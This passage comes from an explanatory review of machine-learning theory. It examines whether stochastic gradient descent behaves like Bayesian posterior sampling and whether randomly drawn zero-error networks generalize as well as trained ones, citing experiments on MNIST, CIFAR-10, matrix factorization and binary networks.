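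The networks were fully connected (mostly with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units), convolutional, or LSTMs. The tasks were to separate odd from even MNIST digits, two groups of clothes in Fashion-MNIST, positive from negative IMDb film reviews, and two kinds of radar signal from the ionosphere. Besides plain SGD, the researchers tested Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, which adapt the step size for each parameter.

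### How close the match is

The clearest result comes from the fully connected network on MNIST, with squared error, 10,000 training images, a million SGD runs and a million posterior samples. Each function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability, and the same few tens of functions had 90% of the total probability under both methods. A typical labelling of the 100 test images has about 50 errors, and only about one in $10^{25}$ has three or fewer, but both methods nearly always produced one with three or fewer.

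The table compares this experiment with three others that used squared error. A shared function is one that appeared in both samples.

| Data and optimiser | Test error, optimiser | Test error, posterior | Optimiser runs ending at a shared function | Posterior samples that are shared functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
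| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The film-review experiment had only 2,200 training runs, so many rare functions would have been missing from one sample by chance. On the ionosphere data, Adam almost always found functions that the posterior sample also contained, but the posterior was spread over many others that Adam never found.

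The hypothesis clearly fails in the last row. SGD found nearly all the functions that the posterior makes likely, but three quarters of its runs ended at other functions, with more than twice the average error. The researchers attribute this to the random labels, which flatten the posterior. Its preference for particular functions is then weaker, and other influences on SGD matter more. More data left fewer likely functions and improved the match. When the MNIST training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, Adam's probabilities moved closer to the posterior's, and its test error fell from 6.65% to 0.89%. The match was therefore worst when many functions were likely, which is when the hypothesis would have had the most to predict.

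### What the optimiser changes

The posterior doesn't depend on how SGD is tuned, so any effect of tuning is a departure from it. These are the test errors of the fully connected network on MNIST, with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images:

| Optimiser | Stopped at zero training error | After 64 more passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
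| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The choice of optimizer changed the error by a factor of 2.6. Training past zero error helped a little and reduced the scatter around the posterior's predictions. With Adam, the error rose with batch size, from 1.13% for batches of 32 images to 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Multiplying the learning rate (the size of each step) by four brought the error for batches of 512 down to 2.14%, and the most likely functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches generalized better.

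The researchers call these second-order effects. They distinguish why large networks generalize at all, which they think the posterior explains, from how to improve a network that already generalizes. That is a reasonable reading, since the gap between 50% and 2% is far larger than the gap between 2.6% and 1%. But predicting which of two low-error functions a network will learn still requires taking the optimiser into account.

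### How much do the plots prove?

The hundreds of functions in the MNIST plot are not independent confirmations. The researchers found that the networks' errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. A few hard images account for most of the errors. If SGD and the posterior give similar error rates for each image, they must also give similar probabilities for the functions. The plot therefore shows something closer to a match between two lists of 100 error rates. That match is still informative, because the posterior calculation involves no training.

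The comparison also covers only a small part of the range of probabilities. A million runs are too few to measure the optimiser probability of a function much rarer than one in 100,000, while the average function has a posterior probability of $10^{-30}$. The researchers can therefore only conjecture that SGD avoids high-error functions as strongly as the posterior does. This limitation matters for any claim about rare outcomes but hardly affects typical ones, since on MNIST all the functions outside the shared set accounted for only 2.3% of the runs.

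The cross-entropy results have two further problems. The researchers calculated posterior probabilities only for functions that the optimiser had found, so the plots can't directly show likely functions that it missed. Expectation propagation also underestimated the probabilities, so the researchers multiplied its estimates by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.6 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Because the last correction is so large, the film-review plot is evidence only about relative probabilities.

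On seven-bit Boolean functions, the researchers could sample the posterior by drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data, instead of using a Gaussian process. SGD's probabilities were again similar in size to the posterior's, although SGD with cross-entropy found the most likely functions about twice as often as the posterior predicts. The targets had to be simple, because random networks would otherwise have fit them too rarely.

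All the tasks had two classes, and the test sets had to be small because doubling their size roughly squares the number of runs needed. The networks were wide enough for the Gaussian-process approximation to work, and very wide networks tend to change their internal features least during training. These results therefore don't establish the same match for narrower networks or for tasks with many possible outputs.

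### Do larger regions catch more training runs?

A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. The optimiser probability measures the size of this basin, and the posterior measures the size of the region of parameter space where the network computes the function and fits the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* argues that if two functions' regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the function with the larger region probably also has the larger basin, because other influences on training are unlikely to cancel such a large difference. The optimiser probability and the posterior match less closely with randomized labels, which fits this argument.

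The argument is heuristic, and it can fail even with a single parameter. Suppose the parameter starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. Values between 3 and 3.001 produce function A, and values between 9 and 10 produce function B. Only these two functions fit the data, and training moves the parameter to the nearer region. A has a posterior probability of 0.1%, but about 60% of training runs end at A.

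The difficulty remains in high-dimensional spaces. In a space with a million dimensions, a ball with a radius only 0.005% larger than another's has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the volume. Small geometric differences can therefore produce enormous ratios of volume, both between basins and between the regions inside them. The argument works only if the shape of the loss links the size of a basin to the size of the region inside it, and nobody has proved that it does in realistic networks.

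The researchers compare training to evolution. The RNA structures found in nature tend to be those that random sequences fold into most often. Evolution reaches these frequent structures first, even if rarer ones would be fitter. The comparison suits training runs that stop at the first zero-error network, because this effect doesn't require a search long enough to reach equilibrium. But it shows only that how often a search finds an outcome can correlate with how often random sampling produces it.

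### SGD as approximate inference

With enough added noise, gradient descent does sample from a posterior. Suppose that training follows the gradient of a loss $L$, shrinks the parameters at a rate $\gamma$, and adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every parameter. This process is called Langevin dynamics. In the long run, the probability density of the parameters settles at

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L(\theta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2}{T}\right),$$

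where $T$, the temperature, measures the strength of the noise. As *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) explains, this is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is a Gaussian with variance $T/\gamma$.

Ordinary training does not meet the conditions. Langevin dynamics needs enough time to cross between all the regions where the loss is low, which could take impossibly long in a large network. Simply turning the noise down to zero does not work either. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of the limits matters. Running the process forever with some noise, then shrinking the noise to zero, gives the posterior's limit, but training without noise from the start can stay in whichever region it first reaches.

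SGD has noise of its own, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what this noise does near a minimum when the learning rate $\eta$ is constant. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction. SGD then wanders around the minimum, and its position has a Gaussian distribution with a covariance $\Sigma$ that satisfies

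$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{b}\, C.$$

Here $A$ is the curvature of the loss, $b$ is the batch size and $C$ is the covariance of the gradient noise from one example. With a single parameter, the variance is $\eta C/(2bA)$. With $N$ training examples, the posterior's variance is $1/(NA)$, so the two variances are equal if $\eta = 2b/(NC)$.

With many parameters, a single learning rate usually can't make SGD's distribution match the posterior exactly. It can if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads equally far in steep and flat directions, whereas the posterior extends further along the flat ones. Mandt and colleagues therefore choose the learning rate and other settings to make the two distributions as similar as possible.

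Their result is useful for sampling around one minimum, but it doesn't support the broader equality, which depends on which minimum SGD reaches. They acknowledge that their assumptions often fail early in the search. The quadratic assumption also fails in networks with many redundant parameters, because the loss is flat in some directions.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do address the choice between minima. They propose that batch noise pushes SGD out of narrow minima and towards those with a large marginal likelihood, which are both low and broad. They measure the noise by

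$$g \approx \frac{\eta N}{b}.$$

In a network with 800 hidden units trained on MNIST, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as the formula predicts if there is one best noise level. The formula also fits the Adam result above, since multiplying both the batch size and the learning rate by four leaves $g$ unchanged. But SGD could favour broad minima without sampling them in proportion to their volume. If the noise level changes which functions SGD finds, SGD cannot match the posterior at every noise level.

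Recent work mostly accepts that the match is inexact. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls exact sampling from the posterior the "strong" volume hypothesis and says it is probably false for real networks. It suggests a weaker condition, that the optimiser only has to sample low-loss parameters reasonably fairly.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as slow diffusion through a porous material. In their theory, SGD settles into a distorted posterior that gives extra weight to regions it can reach easily. They tested this on small networks trained to separate two crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, which is evidence against the two distributions being equal. They nearly coincided after a correction for accessibility,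 but this is limited support for the theory because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the scale of the correction by comparing the theory with the SGD results.

### When posterior samples predict worse

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of finite networks instead of using a Gaussian process. They used a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a network with convolutional and LSTM layers on film reviews. In both cases, the averaged predictions of many sampled networks were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD.

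Predictions improved when they lowered the temperature, which sharpens the posterior as if each training example had occurred many times. On CIFAR-10, the improvement required a temperature below a tenth of the Bayesian value. The problem got worse as networks grew wider or deeper. Poor sampling didn't seem to be the cause, since their sampling method passed several accuracy checks and agreed with a more exact one on small networks. They suspected the prior. A random draw of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters tended to put nearly all images into the same few classes, and no variance they tried for the Gaussian prior solved the problem.

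They also tested whether SGD did better because it stays close to a good starting point. They trained a network with SGD, ran the posterior sampler for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD's advantage didn't depend on using it continuously from the initial parameters.

The results do not directly contradict the MNIST comparison. Wenzel and colleagues compared the quality of predictions, not the frequencies of individual functions. They also used a posterior based on cross-entropy, which allows networks that get some training labels wrong, while $P_B(f|S)$ excludes them. Lowering the temperature favours networks that fit the data more closely, which brings the two posteriors closer together but also changes the prior.

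*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputes the finding. It reports near-optimal performance without lowering the temperature and attributes the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Augmentation can't easily explain the film-review result, because Wenzel and colleagues avoided techniques they thought might distort the likelihood in that experiment. Wenzel's experiments still show that a good match in very wide networks on easy tasks doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

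### Preferences of gradient descent

Gradient descent samples from the posterior in some linear models but not in others. Suppose a model outputs $w \cdot x$, has more weights than training examples, and starts with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. Under squared error, every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training changes only the part of $w$ in their span. The labels determine the final value of that part, and the rest keeps its random initial value. Conditioning the Gaussian on an exact fit gives the same distribution over weights, so gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior in this case. For example, with two weights and the single training example $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1, both methods give $w_1 = 1$ and leave $w_2$ Gaussian.

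With cross-entropy loss, a linear classifier that gets every label right can always lower the loss further by making its weights larger, so the weights grow without limit. The examples closest to the decision boundary then dominate the gradient and push the boundary away from themselves. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

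Suppose a classifier has two weights and no bias term, and its two training inputs have length 1, lie at angles of 0° and 60°, and are both labelled positive. Weight vectors between −30° and 90° fit both examples, and under a Gaussian prior the posterior is uniform over this range. A new input at 130° gets a positive label if the weight vector lies between 40° and 90°, so the posterior probability of that label is 50/120, or about 42%. In the long run, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, 30°, and so always labels the new input negative, while a classifier sampled from the posterior does so about 58% of the time.

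In this example, gradient descent always produces the label that is merely more likely under the posterior. A preference for large margins can also help generalization, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds guarantee low error for classifiers with large margins. But this preference comes from the loss and the optimiser, so counting parameter settings would not reveal it.

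It is unclear how much this affects the MNIST comparison. Soudry and colleagues show that convergence is extremely slow and continues long after the loss has become tiny, but most of the MNIST runs stopped at zero training error. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that fall too slowly as the margin grows. Neither theorem covers ReLU networks like those in the comparison.

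Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that randomly chosen ReLU networks that fit the data generalize when there are enough examples and a much smaller network can explain the data. Generalization in that setting therefore doesn't require a special bias in SGD. The theorem doesn't show which functions SGD finds, so SGD may not match the posterior even when random sampling generalizes well.

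Such a preference is essential in matrix factorization, where a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, so a few patterns determine all its entries. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find low-rank solutions and generalizes well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear, tanh and similar activations, sampling from the posterior generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data.

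The central limit theorem suggests why. In a very wide product, the entries of the resulting matrix become independent Gaussians, so the measurements carry no information about the parts of the matrix they don't cover. Wide ReLU networks don't have this particular defect, because their random outputs for different inputs are correlated. Depth had the opposite effect from width. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with linear activations and normalized Gaussian weights, posterior sampling improves as layers are added and approaches perfect generalization. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried.

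## What happens when networks are drawn at random until they fit the data?

Guess-and-check separates the effect of the prior from that of gradient descent more directly than any comparison of probabilities, because no optimizer influences which zero-error network it finds. If networks found this way do as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD, then SGD's biases can't be why networks generalize.

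There was already some reason to expect this. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and all 13 resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used guess-and-check itself and proposed the volume hypothesis, which states that zero-error networks that generalize well fill much more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, almost any method that finds a zero-error network would find one that generalizes well.

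The experiment used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with over 10,000 parameters, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images given between 2 and 32 training examples. The randomly drawn networks that fit the training examples had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, even though some parameter settings fit the whole training set and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

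However, Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks by training loss and compared only those with similar losses. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most networks found by guess-and-check have relatively high losses. So the original result was that SGD and random sampling generalize about equally well at the same loss. It did not show how much SGD gains by reaching losses that random sampling rarely reaches.

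### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that even the result at equal loss depended on SGD's initial weights. They fitted 2,000 LeNets to the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check accuracy hardly changed, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect the labels in this ReLU network.

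Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network and produce large outputs. Let $z$ be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the output for the other class. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and its slope has size $1/(1+e^z)$, which falls from 0.27 at $z = 1$ to 0.000045 at $z = 10$. So as soon as a network with large outputs gets the labels right, the gradient nearly vanishes and SGD stops making progress, often with a decision boundary very close to the training images. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with networks whose training had stalled.

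With good initialization, the losses that SGD and guess-and-check reach hardly overlap, which makes it difficult to test whether the original claim holds at equal loss. Peleg and Hein created an overlap by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data, and SGD still had the higher test accuracy at equal loss. They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the usual way.

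Peleg and Hein's experiment helps to explain why SGD came so close to the posterior in the previous section's MNIST comparison with a Gaussian process. Most runs in that comparison stopped as soon as the network reached zero training error. Much of SGD's advantage in Peleg and Hein's experiment comes after that point, as further training moves the decision boundary away from the examples.

Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalize as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume of zero-error networks. That seems right for 16 images. But random sampling scored 83%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the prior accounts for a large part of the success.

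### Wider and deeper networks

Widening a network usually helps it generalize, and Chiang and colleagues reported that it also helps networks found by guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein traced that finding to the way the losses were normalized. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted label, so the outputs must be divided by some measure of the weights' size before losses are compared. Chiang and colleagues used the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights.

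That measure tends to grow with width even if the network's behaviour doesn't change. For example, a layer that copies its inputs leaves the distances between them unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is 2 with four units and 10 with a hundred. Wide networks therefore get a higher normalized loss than they should, so networks of different widths with the same normalized loss are not really comparable. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes, which relates the loss to the distance between the images and the decision boundary. With this normalization the trend reversed, and wider random networks did worse at a fixed loss.

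The average test accuracy of all zero-error networks avoids the problem because it needs no normalization. Peleg and Hein measured it for LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, with up to 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 images:

- Extra width improved SGD in every setting. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10, and so did the probability that a random network fits the training set.
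- Extra depth made guess-and-check consistently worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training set.

They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data. They suspect that guess-and-check would also do well if anyone could run it on that much data.

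They also trained the narrowest network on 400 images, and it generalized much better than when it was trained on a few. So the narrow network has parameters that generalize well, but SGD doesn't find them with little data.

### Estimating volumes without guessing

Guess-and-check takes too many draws to tell us what happens with hundreds of examples, especially with ten classes instead of two.

Physicists have a similar problem when they count the microscopic arrangements of a material that have a given energy, because some energies are vastly rarer than others. They call the logarithm of this number, or of the volume, entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied one of the physicists' methods to a small fully connected network classifying points on a spiral. The typical network with zero training error had very high test accuracy,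 which improved with depth.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four machine-learning tasks. They used molecular dynamics, which normally simulates the motion of atoms, with the network's parameters in place of the atoms' positions. As the simulation moves through parameter space, an artificial force steers it away from combinations of training loss and test performance that it has already visited often. The strength of the force needed to even out the visits gives an estimate of the volume of parameter space each combination fills.

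At low training loss, the typical networks were generally better than those found by SGD and similar methods. In the MNIST experiment, they scored about 76%, compared with about 68% for SGD. The journal version (2026) reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks and that, in one task, it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

The MNIST network had only 362 parameters and was trained on 250 images. SGD may be a poor optimiser for a network that small, since there are few ways around any barrier in the loss. The comparison would then reveal a weakness that SGD would not have on wider networks, more than a strength of typical solutions. Still, the result contradicts any rule that zero-error networks need gradient descent to generalize.

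Related work suggests that the advantage is largest when training is slow to find a general solution. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an especially large advantage in networks that show grokking. The paper likens gradient descent to cooling a liquid so quickly that it hardens into a glass before it can form a crystal. In this analogy, the glass is a solution that doesn't generalize, where the network gets stuck. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorize new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, fell to about 75%. Networks with the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how robust that accuracy is.

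### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau algorithm

One group had found that random networks did worse than networks trained with SGD, and another had found that they did as well or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko proposed that the amount of data explains the difference. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used more. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

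Each weight in their networks is either −1 or +1, so a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ settings and its volume is a count. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The base network has about 76,000 weights, so nobody can list the settings. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates $g$ with a random walk:

1. Start from any setting, with the estimate $g = 1$ for every pair $(A,Q)$ and an update factor $f = e \approx 2.718$. Keep a separate tally of visits to each pair.
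2. Propose a new setting by flipping a few weights chosen at random (three to nine in these experiments), and measure its accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move there with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by $f$ and add one to its tally.
5. When all pairs have had a similar number of visits, replace $f$ with its square root, reset the tallies and continue. Stop when $f$ is so close to 1 that the estimates no longer change much.

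Suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as its neighbour. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at the larger pair. If the estimates are right, however, step 3 accepts only one in a million proposed moves from the smaller pair to the larger one. This offsets the difference in size, so the walk visits both equally often. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. Evenly spread visits therefore suggest that the estimates have the right proportions.

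To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks that made at most five training errors and had test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They divided this range among several random walks, which occasionally exchanged settings. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The number of zero-error networks falls steeply on both sides of the peak, so one drawn at random almost always has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table gives this accuracy first and then the average for networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units in its fully connected layer.

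| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
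| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. The peaks also get narrower as the training set grows, so zero-error networks generalize more alike. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias is essential when data are scarce and matters less as the data increase.

### Does the amount of data settle the dispute?

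Gradient descent's lead over randomly drawn networks is smaller with 600 training images than with 30 in every case, but even with 600 it ranges from 5.4 to 13.5 points. For the deeper network on MNIST, the lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. When gradient descent used small random batches instead of the whole training set, its lead grew over the same interval in three of the six cases, though these increases are small compared with the variation between training runs.

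A gap in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's error rate under random sampling was 1.7 times its rate under gradient descent. With 600 images it was 2.2 times, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Measured by accuracy above chance, the base network's gap on MNIST narrowed, as random sampling rose from 38% of gradient descent's figure to 83%. In all six cases, gradient descent with 300 images did better than random sampling with 600, which is perhaps the most practical comparison.

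The data support the claim that the prior explains more of a network's success as the training set grows, but they don't show that random sampling catches up. Extrapolating from three sizes to the tens of thousands of images in a normal training set would be risky. The close match with the Gaussian-process posterior on MNIST is better evidence for large training sets, but it covers only very wide networks and two classes.

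The amount of data alone can't reconcile the earlier results either. Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment used 250 images, well within the range that Pakman and colleagues covered, yet typical networks beat SGD by about eight points. With 300 images, the typical binary network was 8 to 17 points worse than gradient descent. The experiments differ in many ways, but network size is an obvious possible explanation. Yang and colleagues had about two images for every three parameters, whereas Pakman and colleagues had at most one for every hundred or so. The amount of data relative to network size may matter more than the amount of data, but nobody has varied the two separately in the same experiment.

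Binary weights limit the comparison further. Gradient descent can't make small changes to a weight that is either −1 or +1, so Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which updates a continuous copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute outputs. Both this training method and the set of available networks differ from those in ordinary deep learning, and it isn't clear whether the gap would be larger or smaller with continuous weights.

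### What theory predicts about width and depth

The matrix factorization theorems from the previous section are directly relevant to this dispute. They show that width harms random sampling and depth helps it. Alexander and colleagues describe the width result as the first standard case in which guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show both effects. Suppose the top row is 4, 2, the bottom row starts with 2, and the task is to fill in the missing entry. If the matrix has rank one, each row is a multiple of the other, so the missing entry must be 1.

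We can build the matrix by multiplying a 2 × $k$ matrix by a $k$ × 2 matrix, both with random Gaussian entries, and keep only the products that match the three known entries. With $k = 1$, every product has rank one, so every match gives the correct missing entry. As $k$ grows, the four entries approach independent Gaussians, so the three known entries give less and less information about the fourth. In the limit, the missing entry is as likely to be negative as positive.

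Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the differences. The product then stretches one direction far more than any other, so it is close to rank one. A deep product that matches the three known entries will therefore usually have a fourth entry close to 1.

These are theorems about the prior in one kind of model, and the experiments with classifiers don't follow the same pattern:

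| Work | Setting | Random solutions in wider networks | Random solutions in deeper networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peleg and Hein | Image classifiers, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | Binary image classifiers, 30 to 600 images | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Better in three, worse in three |
| Zhang | Small network, spiral data | | Better |
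| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |

No general rule about width or depth survives this comparison. What an extra layer does to the prior depends on the architecture, and whether the change helps depends on the task. A preference for rank one is ideal for completing a rank-one matrix, but there is no reason to expect a similar benefit for telling birds from ships, one of Peleg and Hein's tasks. The more consistent finding is that extra width improves SGD relative to random sampling. Peleg and Hein found this for classifiers and Alexander and colleagues for matrices, and it also fits Yang and colleagues' observation that typical solutions lose their advantage in wide networks. (In the binary networks, the gap hardly depended on width.)

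### Large basins are not always good ones

The experiments above measure the total volume of all the good zero-error networks. Another line of work measures the region around a single trained network, which researchers call a basin. A solution is flat if its parameters can change a lot without raising the training loss much, and sharp if they can't. An old idea in machine learning is that flat solutions generalize better.

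Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested how the size of a basin depends on the training data. From a trained network, they moved in 500 random directions and recorded the distance $r$ at which the training loss rose above a threshold. With $n$ parameters, the volume of the basin is

$$V = V_{\text{ball}} \times \text{average of } r^n,$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball with radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The method misses any part of the basin that isn't reachable in a straight line, and the few longest distances dominate the average, so it is useful for comparing basins of very different sizes but not for measuring them exactly.

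Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set to find bad solutions for comparison. The resulting networks still fitted the original images but generalized poorly, and their basins were much smaller, which agrees with the volume hypothesis. Even adding about 3% wrong examples made a noticeable difference.

They then looked for unusually good solutions. A fully connected network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images had a test accuracy of 97.7%, and one trained on only 60 images had 67.5%. Both networks fit the 60 images, but the worse one had by far the larger basin when measured on those images. The same was true for CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets.

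So a large basin doesn't guarantee good generalization, and with little data the best solutions are sharp. More data help because they shrink the basins of worse solutions faster than those of better ones. In these MNIST networks, the largest distance within the basin reached by training fell roughly as the number of images to the power −0.18. Going from 60 images to 60,000 reduces that distance to about 28%, which shrinks the basin's volume by a factor of about $10^{550}$ for every thousand parameters.

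In two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a rolled-up surface, training sometimes found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many small basins that together they fill more volume than the larger ones. They can't check this with their method, which measures one basin at a time.

The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict about grokking. In modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily during training while test accuracy rose, whereas *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* found that solutions that generalize have high entropy. Both can be true if the solutions that generalize have small basins but are very numerous.

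### Three claims under one name

Researchers use "volume hypothesis" for several claims, and evidence for one need not support another:

- Among zero-error networks, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. Chiang and colleagues proposed this claim, and guess-and-check and the Wang-Landau algorithm test it.
- Training tends to find solutions with large basins of low training loss. Fan and colleagues test this claim, which does not mention test accuracy.
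- Training finds each function in proportion to its volume. This is the "strong" version from the previous section, and it is the most demanding, because it has to hold for individual functions.

Fan and colleagues' image experiments support the claim about basins, but they also show that, with 60 images, the solutions with large basins are mediocre. Networks drawn at random can also generalize well above chance even if training doesn't sample fairly, as in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

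Whether typical zero-error networks generalize well also depends on the comparison. With 16 images, they generalize well compared with coin tosses and badly compared with networks trained by SGD. This explains some of the disagreement between Chiang and colleagues, who wanted to know why networks with so many parameters generalize at all, and Peleg and Hein, who wanted to know what SGD adds.

### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

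Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias, rather than being a competing explanation of why networks generalize. If the induced prior favours simple functions and the true labels come from a simple function, that function and others close to it will have a large share of the volume that fits the data.

They argue that the volume hypothesis by itself is either tautological or ill-defined, because a network and a training set don't determine which solutions generalize. Take the first section's example of a threshold unit trained on two inputs. Most of the parameter volume that fits the training data gives the correct output for the unseen input 1,1 if the true function is OR and the wrong output if it is XOR, although the training set and all the volumes are the same in both cases. The prior, by contrast, is defined before anyone chooses a target function.

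The argument gets the order of explanation right, and it predicts that the volume hypothesis should fail when the labels are complex for the network in question. It also removes the need to choose between the two ideas. But a prior could favour the right functions for some reason other than their simplicity. For example, a convolutional network is built to treat nearby pixels as related. Pakman and colleagues measured the accuracy of their random networks but not their complexity, so their experiments can't show whether simplicity is why the typical solution improves with more data.

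## Does the bias at initialization still matter for large trained models?

The guess-and-check experiments used small networks, and most comparisons with the Bayesian posterior treated the network as infinitely wide. A large language model is neither small nor infinitely wide, and it is infeasible to sample random networks until one writes fluent text.

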